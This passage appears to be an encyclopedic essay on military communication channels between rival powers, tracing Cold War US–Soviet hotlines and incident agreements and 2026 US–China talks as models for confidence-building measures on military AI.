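# Official military talks on AI between rival powers

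## What military channels between rivals are and why AI came onto their agenda

Armed forces that regard each other as possible enemies still communicate through standing arrangements that officials call military-to-military channels. These are regular meetings, telephone lines and message links between two defence establishments. One of them, a US–China working group on crisis communication, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Neither side's account of the meeting mentioned artificial intelligence. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) carries the account from the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025), and Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) carries the one from the Chinese defence ministry. The two governments were discussing AI in a separate dialogue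 led by civilian officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place under their economic and trade consultations.

The same split appears in the results of the September 2026 summit in Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI dialogue and a new line for reporting AI incidents as item seven of eight. It puts the two militaries' plan for a memorandum on crisis communication after the numbered list, next to the search for the remains of missing American servicemembers. On the public record, the officials who discuss AI meet separately from the officers who would have to handle a crisis involving a military AI system.

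### The kinds of channel

Formal military ties between the United States and China date from 1979 and have never been steady. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) shows that reported contacts peaked at 41 in 2014 and never exceeded 20 a year under the first Trump administration. Rivals elsewhere use much the same channels, though the participants' ranks differ widely.

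| Channel | Who takes part | How often | What the participants can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summits | Heads of state or government, with a few ministers | Irregular; Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 by late November, with a fourth meeting due in December | Whether other channels open or resume; broad principles |
| Ministers' calls and meetings | Defence ministers | No fixed calendar; sometimes beside a regional conference | Political messages to the other side; instructions to their own staffs |
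| Policy talks | Senior defence officials; for the US and China, a deputy assistant secretary and a major general | Yearly, when relations allow | The coming year's programme of contacts |
| Working groups | Mid-level officials and officers, such as a Pentagon director and a senior colonel | Yearly for US–China crisis communication | Practical procedures, usually for superiors to approve |
| Operators' talks | Naval and air officers; regional commanders | US–China maritime talks: an annual session plus working group meetings. Commanders' calls: by arrangement | How crews apply existing safety rules; the next agenda |
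| Hotlines | Leaders, ministers or officers, depending on the line | Whenever one side calls and the other answers | Nothing in themselves; they carry warnings, explanations and notifications |
| Multilateral meetings | Officials of several states, as in the P5 process of the five recognised nuclear powers or the NATO–Russia Council | Regular in principle | Joint statements, where every member agrees |

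Authority in this system comes from the top. US and Chinese defence officials met at the Pentagon in January 2024 to carry out a decision their presidents had made the previous November (Kuramitsu 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). Chinese spokesmen still describe even routine meetings as carrying out what the two presidents have agreed. A colonel in a working group seems unlikely to raise AI in any depth without instructions.

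The lower channels do have the advantage of meeting regularly. Since 1998, US and Chinese naval and air officers have met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a forum for safety at sea and in the air. They met in Hawaii on 18–20 November 2025 (Jiang, *China, US militaries maintain working-level contact*, 2025) and in Shanghai on the same dates in 2026. In Shanghai, they reviewed the past year's conduct under their rules for encounters and settled the agenda for 2027 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2026). Contact between commanders is rarer. The Watch, a US military journal, mentions a video call in September 2024 between the head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the head of China's Southern Theater Command.

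Hotlines are meant for emergencies, but they help only if someone with authority answers. The record between the United States and China is poor. The two militaries agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008 and added video in 2015, but an analysis in War on the Rocks concludes that such mechanisms generally failed to work as the United States had expected when tensions rose to risky levels.

### How to read a readout

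Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from readouts, the short public summaries that each government writes separately and issues afterwards. The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) is typical. It covers two days of talks in three paragraphs. It names the heads of both delegations but reports only what the U.S. head, Deputy Assistant Secretary Alvaro Smith, "reiterated" and "explained", verbs that commit only the speaker. It omits the replies of his Chinese counterpart, Major General Ye Jiang.

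"The two sides agreed" is a stronger formula, but a reader should still check for it in the other side's text. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea and agreed that Iran cannot have one. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The White House has also left things out. Fox News pointed out that its readout of one meeting omitted Taiwan, which was central to the meeting by China's account. In September, CBS News reported, the White House said the presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

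Rivals sometimes use the same term to mean different things. Both governments said in May that they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability", which arms controllers use to mean that neither side gains by striking first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two governments define it differently, and the Arms Control Association thinks China's version is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance.

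On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describe the commitment as covering first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". These differ greatly in scope, and only an agreed text could settle which is meant.

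A government's silence on a subject is the hardest thing to interpret. If it leaves AI out of its readout, it chose not to publicise the subject, but its officers may or may not have discussed it. A delay in commenting can also be informative. The Chinese defence ministry commented on the November working group ten days after the meeting, in reply to a journalist's question.

### Official and unofficial tracks

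All the channels in the table are track 1 diplomacy, which the U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* defines as government-to-government contact through formal channels. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "track two" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile nations. No government officials take part in track 2 talks. In track 1.5 talks, which fall between the two, officials meet with outside experts and speak in a personal capacity.

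Neither unofficial form can bind a government. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the US Institute of Peace, explains that they are useful because people can depart from their talking points, try out an idea without seeing it in the newspapers, and stay in touch after official talks break down. The ideas have little effect on policy unless they then reach someone in office, through a briefing or a memo. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, the standard example of success, started on track 2 and finished on track 1.

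Unofficial (track 2) talks on AI began before official ones. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast episode from the summer of 2026, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, which is longer than the American and Chinese governments have held official talks on the subject.

### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Official channels can produce arms control or confidence-building measures. Arms control limits how many weapons a state may have, of what type, where it may put them or what it may do with them, and often includes some means of checking. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as giving notice of an exercise or following a rule of behaviour at sea, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting weapons.

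The United States and China signed two memoranda in 2014. Under one, each side notifies the other of major military activities, and the second sets rules for safe encounters between ships and, since 2015, between aircraft. Officials on both sides have argued that the rules work, but the Congressional Research Service points to at least nine incidents between US and Chinese aircraft over the South China Sea from March to May 2020, all of which the Pentagon publicly called unsafe. The rules are voluntary and carry no penalty, so their value depends on whether commanders choose to follow them in a given encounter.

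*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not slow either country's development of AI or alter the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. One reason to start with such measures is that limits on military AI would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missile silos, but nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person to approve each shot, and an update could change that overnight. Another reason is that China has long declined formal negotiations to limit its nuclear weapons.

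### How military AI could start or worsen a crisis

AI came onto this agenda gradually. In January 2021 the Congressional Research Service still listed AI, with space and cyber, among subjects that some policymakers wanted to discuss with the Chinese military. Later that year China published a position paper on military AI that, Lonergan notes, warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. In 2024 the U.S. and Chinese presidents affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing also worries about how AI might affect the security of the Communist Party's rule, a concern Washington does not share in the same form.

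Much military use of AI, such as office work, need not worry a rival. The main concerns are decision support, autonomous weapons and vehicles, and nuclear command. The danger in each case is mostly inferred from how the systems work, because the public record contains few, if any, crises between nuclear powers that AI caused.

Decision-support software combines satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals into a picture of what the enemy is doing. Some of it also recommends targets. The most obvious risk is that the software is wrong. It has no examples of a real war between great powers to learn from, so if it has learned what an invasion fleet looks like from exercises and simulations, it may classify an unusually large exercise as an attack. A staff officer who has seen the software be right a hundred times has little reason to doubt it, and even less time to check. Speed makes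 this worse. If both headquarters can go from detection to a list of targets in minutes, each has a motive to act before the other, and ministers lose the hours they might have used to telephone their counterparts.

Autonomous weapons and vehicles can steer themselves or pick out and attack targets without a person approving each step. The main problem with them is misread intent. If an uncrewed boat swerves towards a destroyer because its collision-avoidance software has misjudged a wave, the destroyer's captain cannot know whether an admiral ordered the manoeuvre. A human crew could answer the radio and apologise, but the uncrewed boat's owners may not yet know that anything has happened. Shooting down a drone kills nobody, so a commander may think it a low-risk way to make a point, while the drone's owner sees an attack on its forces. Two autonomous systems that respond to each other could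 also trade several moves before an officer on either side steps in.

Nuclear command, control and communications means the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry out the order. AI could be used at the warning stage to sort sensor data, long before anyone lets a machine decide whether to launch. A false alarm at this stage is especially dangerous because a leader who believes missiles are on the way has only minutes to decide. A promise to keep a human in control of the final decision offers less protection than it appears to if that person sees only what the software has passed on. Even without a malfunction, a government may disperse its forces early in a crisis if it believes that a rival's AI can find its hidden missiles, or that the rival has automated part of its response. To the rival, this would look like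 preparation for a strike.

Talks are better suited to some of these dangers than to others. Officers can explain beforehand how an uncrewed vessel behaves when it loses contact with its operators, and they can clarify after an accident that it was unintentional. They can also agree on what terms mean. Michael Chase, then the Pentagon official responsible for China, told Defense One (2024) that the year's mid-level talks had included discussions to clarify terminology. A hotline can't help when a clash ends before anyone can call, so it would be more useful to agree in advance to keep certain decisions slow.

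### Why rivals talk, and why they hold back

American officials argue that talking reduces misperception. In *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, delivered in the summer of 2026, Smith said that open lines between the militaries prevent miscalculation, and that Washington wants them to last whatever happens in the wider relationship. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent similarly described the AI dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Another motive for talking is that each side learns about the other. The Congressional Research Service describes the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, as eager to study the more open US military but reluctant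 to let the US study it in return.

Chinese officials explain that reluctance by arguing that theirs is the weaker force and that openness would expose its weaknesses. The United States also limits what it shares. In 1999 Congress barred military contacts that would create a security risk by exposing the Chinese military to any of twelve areas of US operations, including nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance. A frank conversation about military AI would come close to several of these areas. Even a reassuring disclosure can be risky, because an army that explains where in the process a human approves an attack also shows its rival which communications link to jam.

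Some American critics of military contact say that joint exercises, even ones without combat drills, give the Chinese military prestige as well as experience. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large Pacific naval exercise, citing China's militarisation of the South China Sea. Other critics suspect that a government can use talks to gain time, getting credit for attending meetings while it builds what it likes. In an article quoted by The Watch, Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, complained that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road" despite repeated American attempts. The US side also has reservations about where AI talks might lead. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

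Defenders of military contact acknowledge that many meetings achieve little but argue, according to the Congressional Research Service, that even unproductive talks make a turbulent relationship somewhat more predictable. Critics would rather make each meeting conditional on what China delivers. For AI, the disagreement is mainly about whether officers who have never discussed these systems in calm times could understand each other's explanations in a crisis.

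## Cold War models: the US–Soviet hotline, naval incident talks and notification centres

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first crisis channel in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. By 1989 they had added rules for nuclear accidents, encounters at sea, missile launches and troops operating near each other. None of these arrangements limited weapons. People who want the great powers to agree on rules for military AI often use them as models, especially the 1972 naval agreement.

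| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who tells whom | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | An emergency, as either leader sees it | One head of government writes to the other | Prompt delivery, on a link that runs all the time | Nothing; neither side has to reply |
| Accidental nuclear war agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents, strange objects on warning systems, some missile launches | Government to government, by hotline if urgent | Immediately; before a launch | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless; consultations if both agree |
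| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres, harassment, or planned activities that endanger ships or aircraft | Ship to ship by signal; navy to navy through attachés | Signals at once; three to five days' notice of planned activities | The two navies discuss complaints once a year |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Notices due under other agreements | Centre to centre | Around the clock | Regular meetings of the centres' staff |
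| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Any launch of a strategic ballistic missile | Centre to centre | At least 24 hours ahead | Consultations if both agree |
| Dangerous Military Activities agreement, 1989 | Accidental border crossings, harmful lasers, interference with command networks, hampering in agreed zones | Unit to unit by radio; military chiefs through attachés | At once by radio | The accused unit investigates; a joint commission meets yearly |

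### A written line between leaders

The United States and the Soviet Union took about six months to agree on the hotline. The United States proposed it at a disarmament conference on 12 December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. Earlier arms control talks had produced very little, and the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy institute, describes the hotline as the first exception.

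The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone that films tend to show. The terms are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*. Each side wrote in its own language and had to translate what it received. The United States gave Moscow four sets of English-language machines and got four Russian sets in return. Each government prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and handed them to the other's embassy. The main circuit ran through London and Copenhagen, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (2021), and a radio circuit served as a backup.

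A written hotline message gives staff an exact wording to translate and gives the leader some time to think, whereas an interpreter on a telephone call has to work at once and may get the tone wrong.

Both governments promised to keep the hotline working and to deliver messages promptly to the head of government, but they did not promise to use it in any particular event or to answer. They used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The Pentagon ran the American end. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) rated the hotline the fastest and most direct connection in an emergency. Ordinary diplomatic channels were adequate when time was less pressing. The Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* explains that a 1984 agreement added facsimile machines, which let leaders send maps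 and charts as well as text.

### Accidents, false alarms and missile launches

The hotline memorandum left each leader to decide when to write. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (text from the U.S. Department of State), which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in September 1971, lists events that each government must report. Each side must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must give advance notice of a planned missile launch if the missile will leave its national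 territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may ask for information, but the agreement sets no deadline for an answer.

The clause on warning systems comes closer than anything else in these agreements to the worry about AI and false alarms, but it covers only objects that a system detects and cannot identify. If software confidently mislabels a harmless object as a missile, the officers on duty will treat it as identified, and may prepare for an attack when they should be contacting Moscow or Washington. Each government also judges for itself whether an event is risky enough to report.

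Notices like these need an office to send and receive them. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with a dedicated link between them. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea. The centres initially carried the missile launch notices that earlier agreements required, and neither government meant them to manage crises. They have a practical advantage over a hotline that leaders seldom use, because routine traffic shows the staff that the link works and that someone is at the other end.

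The launch notification agreement of 1988 added missile launch notices to the messages the centres carried. It requires each side to tell the other the planned date, launch area and area of impact at least 24 hours before launching any strategic ballistic missile from land or from a submarine (text reprinted in Russian Life, 2009). The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never took effect, would have required notice of most launches of land-based missiles but none of submarine launches.

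The two governments reached the new agreement in about two weeks. Negotiators had already drafted a similar procedure for the future START treaty on strategic weapons. In mid-May 1988 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, suggested signing it separately, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), and the two governments did so in Moscow on 31 May. This has proved useful since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Three months later, Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) found that the two countries were still exchanging launch notices. Russia and China have a similar agreement, as do India and Pakistan.

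### How the navies came to an agreement

Soviet warships mostly stayed near their own coasts until the navy grew rapidly in the mid-1960s. After that they met American ships far more often, and crews on both sides passed too close, bumped each other's hulls and rehearsed attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, during one of several close passes at the carrier USS Essex. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) also describes a collision in the Sea of Japan between Soviet warships and the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to keep them from disrupting another carrier's flights.

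The United States had proposed talks that March. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, and that the two sides then reached agreement in two rounds, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Secretary of the Navy John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during the summit between President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

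The negotiators discussed whether to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they settled on general rules of conduct instead and agreed that they could return to the question. They also left out encounters between submarines, which *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes to American insistence.

The rules are mostly about seamanship. Ships must stay well clear of each other to avoid collision. They must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations or endanger traffic in crowded sea lanes. A ship following another to watch it must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the ban on simulated attacks, which includes aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side.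 Crews may not throw objects at the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must use the greatest caution near ships and aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships.

Agreed signals let crews apply the rules without a common language. A carrier's crew can signal that it is about to launch aircraft, so the other captain knows why the carrier is holding its course. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

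If a captain breaks a rule, the offended navy complains through its naval attaché, the officer who represents it at an embassy. Delegations from the two navies then discuss the year's incidents at an annual review. No third party rules on the complaint, and there is no penalty. The agreement also created a committee, whose first meeting led to a 1973 protocol in which both sides promised not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

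### The annual review after Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 strained this procedure. The following spring, the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County, a landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations between 11 and 18 April 1980, and of two more by the end of the month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), by David Winkler, a naval historian who wrote a book on the agreement, describes what happened next.

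American officers protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, but the next annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. Officials in the Secretary of Defense's office had already considered a delay or a move to neutral Vienna. On 29 April a vice admiral asked that office to approve a 90-day postponement if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could then say that the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. His view prevailed, and two weeks later the delegation was in Moscow to discuss the Harlan County.

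The Americans showed their displeasure by cutting back the social programme and refusing lavish outings outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The cutbacks continued under President Ronald Reagan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. In 1982 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. Winkler nonetheless calls the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 cordial.

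Both navies also benefited from the naval incident talks. Secretary of the Navy John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained about how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

### How far the agreement reduced incidents

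The usual evidence for a drop in incidents is a remark Lehman made in 1985, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, that they were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He gave no count, and even a good count would be hard to interpret. All eight violations alleged in April 1980 arose from one ship's visit to one exercise, so a single voyage could noticeably change a year's total. Captains also have more reason to record incidents when they know a complaint will reach the other navy, which would raise the figures even if conduct improved. A fall in the early 1970s could be partly due to better relations in general, or to the navies' growing experience of working close together.

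Lehman's examples from 1983 are more persuasive because they trace complaints through meetings to changes in behaviour on both sides, though he was speaking as the civilian head of one of the two navies. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the agreement did reduce the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". He wants a similar agreement for AI, so he might have been tempted to claim more.

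The rules did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet vessels bumped US Navy ships in the Black Sea in a legal dispute over the right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, and both captains acted deliberately.

The Incidents at Sea agreement has outlasted the Soviet Union. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* records a review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the agreement as in force in January 2020.

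### The 1989 agreement and invisible causes

In June 1989 the heads of the Soviet and US armed forces, General Mikhail Moiseyev and Admiral William Crowe, signed an agreement that extended the naval approach to land and air. Military officers led the negotiations for the first time, according to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities* from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

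The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) covers four things that forces might do when close to each other in peacetime: entering the other side's territory by mistake or in an emergency, using a laser that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side within an agreed "Special Caution Area", and interfering with the other side's command networks. Annexes give the radio frequencies for each kind of contact. When aircraft come within sight of each other, for instance, their crews must listen on 121.5 or 243 megahertz. If they have no common language, they use a table of set phrases, and if the radio fails, they use visual signals. The chief of one armed force sends reports of incidents to the other side's defence attaché in the same capital. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to discuss compliance.

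The provisions on lasers and command networks are the most relevant to software, because they deal with problems whose cause is invisible. A unit that suspects the other side of interfering with its network may report this by radio. The other unit then checks its own activities and must stop them if they are the cause. The laser procedure is stricter, because a unit using a laser nearby must investigate if it receives a complaint. Neither procedure requires the complaining side to see the other side's equipment.

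Agreements on military incidents can only work when neither side wants the incident. Officials told the *Los Angeles Times* ("Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd") that the US–Soviet pact on accidental clashes applied to unintentional acts and would not have covered events like the Soviet shooting down of a South Korean airliner in 1983.

### A proposal for autonomous systems

Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The agreement would set written rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave when they meet another country's forces. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and officers would consult when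 questions came up, perhaps over a hotline. The agreement would not need to be legally binding.

A second proposed precedent, after the naval agreement, is prize law, the old European rules for capturing ships in wartime. A captain at sea for months could not ask his government for instructions, so the rules set out in advance which ships he could attack and how he had to treat their crews. A drone that has lost contact with its operators is similarly unable to ask for instructions.

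Horowitz and Scharre argue that the best rules are ones a state would hurt itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. For autonomous craft, they suggest each state could announce that its systems will fire only if fired upon. If every state kept to this, an accidental encounter should not turn into a battle. They also describe a rule that failed. Under prize law, submarines were expected to surface before attacking merchant ships, which left the submarines exposed. In the First World War the advantage of ignoring the rule was too great, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. States might also ignore a rule that made drones easy to destroy.

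Few people have worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. After a workshop on the project, one participant guessed that more hours of thought had gone into confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all previous work combined. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises the case for acting soon, which is that armed forces can already use the technology but its military forms are not yet fixed. A later report for CNAS (2024) focused on uncrewed systems and the risk of incidents between the United States and China. In 2026, Horowitz still presented the agreement as a goal for negotiations.

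### Does the naval model fit AI?

The most common objection is that software, unlike a ship, cannot be seen. Horowitz and Scharre reply that a rule can apply to conduct. If an uncrewed boat comes too close, the other side can observe and record it without knowing anything about its code. This seems right for encounters at sea and in the air, at least in peacetime. The approach doesn't work for decision-support software inside a headquarters, which has no outward behaviour for a rival to observe. Observing what a drone did also doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Horowitz acknowledges that it is particularly hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident.

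The 1989 procedure could help with some of this. One side would report that the other's drone was behaving dangerously, and the owner would investigate and stop it without showing anyone the code. But a jammer is easier to find than a fault in a system that learned its behaviour from data. The owner may take weeks to find the fault, or may never find it. A workable version would probably have to require the owner to withdraw the system first and explain later.

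The existing rules already cover drones poorly. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US Air Force drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it, then struck and destroyed it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that these actions would have broken the Incidents at Sea agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. The 1989 agreement defines an aircraft as any military aircraft, without mentioning a crew, but the Russian pilot's actions are not clearly among its four dangerous activities. Closing this gap would not require agreement on what AI is, and this looks like the easiest part of the naval model to update.

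Agreed signals are harder to transfer. A machine can broadcast signals reliably, and could alert nearby ships that it has lost contact with its operator. Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts, but they warn that a signal people trust and misunderstand may be as dangerous as no signal. A state could also lie, and "levels of autonomy" are hard to define for a craft that switches between modes. The naval rules would also need rewriting, because a captain understands an instruction to use caution or avoid embarrassing another ship, but a programmer needs something more exact. The fixed distances that negotiators rejected in 1972 might suit machines better than they suited crews.

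The annual reviews of naval incidents relied on officers who knew each other's work. A Soviet admiral could hear a complaint about a dangerous pass by an aircraft and tell his pilots to stop. For AI there may be no single counterpart with that authority, since the people who operate a system are often not the people who trained it or can change it. The current US–China AI dialogue does not solve this problem, because civilian economic officials lead it.

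Low publicity also helped. Naval officers could admit a problem in a closed meeting without seeming to give in, though Lehman praised the results in public. Horowitz and Scharre make the same case for private talks on AI, in which officers could ask questions and feel less pressure to look tough. Leaders have made that harder by treating AI as a contest, which no president did with the rules for overtaking ships at sea. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Lonergan cites as a sign of how central AI has become to the rivalry.

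The Soviet Navy operated around the world and could harass American ships as easily as they could harass Soviet ones. This parity meant that both sides gained from stopping. Pedrozo argued in 2012 that the Chinese navy had no such global standing and that an agreement would give it prestige while the United States got nothing in return. He also thought that existing rules were sufficient. His point about standing is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. Another problem is that many US–China encounters take place in waters where China claims rights that Washington rejects, which makes them more like the Black Sea bumping of 1988 than careless flying. Better signals will not prevent an unsafe manoeuvre that a commander orders to make a legal point.

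Lonergan, who compared the Cold War with the present in 2026, thinks the Cold War record can help somewhat in judging the prospects for AI measures between Washington and Beijing, but that the political setting and the technology create new difficulties and new opportunities. There is some Chinese interest in Cold War models. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou Bo, a former senior colonel in the Chinese military, recommends that the two countries build on Cold War practice and extend it to AI, cyber and space. He notes that American and Soviet professionals kept talking, and even strengthened their contacts, while their governments were hostile.

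The naval agreement also mostly avoided the risk that openness exposes weaknesses, because keeping a safe distance at sea reveals almost nothing. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) count this risk among the general obstacles to arms control. It applies more strongly to AI talks, since explaining military software can reveal a good deal. Advice on testing AI may also make a rival's weapons more reliable, and so more effective, a risk that had little parallel at sea. Horowitz would like to find safety methods that can be shared without this effect, but concedes that it is technically unclear how that would work.

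## US–Russia stability talks and NATO–Russia contacts before and after 2022

The Cold War agreements gave Washington and Moscow procedures for reporting accidents and complaining about dangerous manoeuvres, but no regular forum for discussing new military technologies. In September 2021 the two governments created one as a working group within their Strategic Stability Dialogue, which covered nuclear arms and other capabilities with strategic effects. The group's remit was broad enough to include artificial intelligence, but the joint statements from the talks do not mention it. Less than five months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States broke off the dialogue.

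### The expert groups of 2020

The first Trump administration held several rounds of the dialogue between September 2017 and August 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*. Much of the argument was about New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire in February 2021, and the two sides failed to agree on extending it.

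In the summer of 2020, the United States and Russia set up expert groups on nuclear warheads and doctrine, verification, and space, as Bugos (2021) explains in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*. An expert on doctrine could reasonably have asked how far the other side had automated its warning and launch procedures. But the negotiators were mainly trying to count warheads, and they failed even at that. A plan to extend New START for a year while both countries froze their numbers of warheads collapsed because the Americans also wanted detailed definitions and verification, which the Russians rejected.

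### The 2021 dialogue and its working groups

Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years in February 2021 and revived the two countries' stability dialogue at their Geneva summit on 16 June. The *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2021) presented the extension as proof that the two countries could reduce nuclear risk even when relations were tense. The presidents wanted the new talks to lay the groundwork for later arms control and risk reduction measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021) notes that the extended treaty did not cover all nuclear weapons, or the other factors that might make nuclear use more likely.

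Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*, called the summit announcement the first step in a process that could be long and contentious. Biden, more impatient, told reporters that within six months to a year they would know whether the two countries had "a strategic dialogue that matters".

The first session took place on 28 July. Afterwards the State Department said that officials would meet informally over the summer to choose subjects for new expert groups. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, led their delegations at a second session in Geneva on 30 September. The joint statement, carried by the Russian state news agency TASS, announced a Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control and a Working Group on Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects. The first would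 presumably consider what should follow New START. Both were supposed to start work before a third full session.

The two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that September that the United States wanted to limit new kinds of intercontinental nuclear delivery systems, cover all nuclear warheads (including short-range "tactical" ones), and preserve New START's limits. Russia wanted what it called a "new security equation" covering every weapon that affects strategic stability, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. That would have included American missile defences, which Washington did not want to negotiate about.

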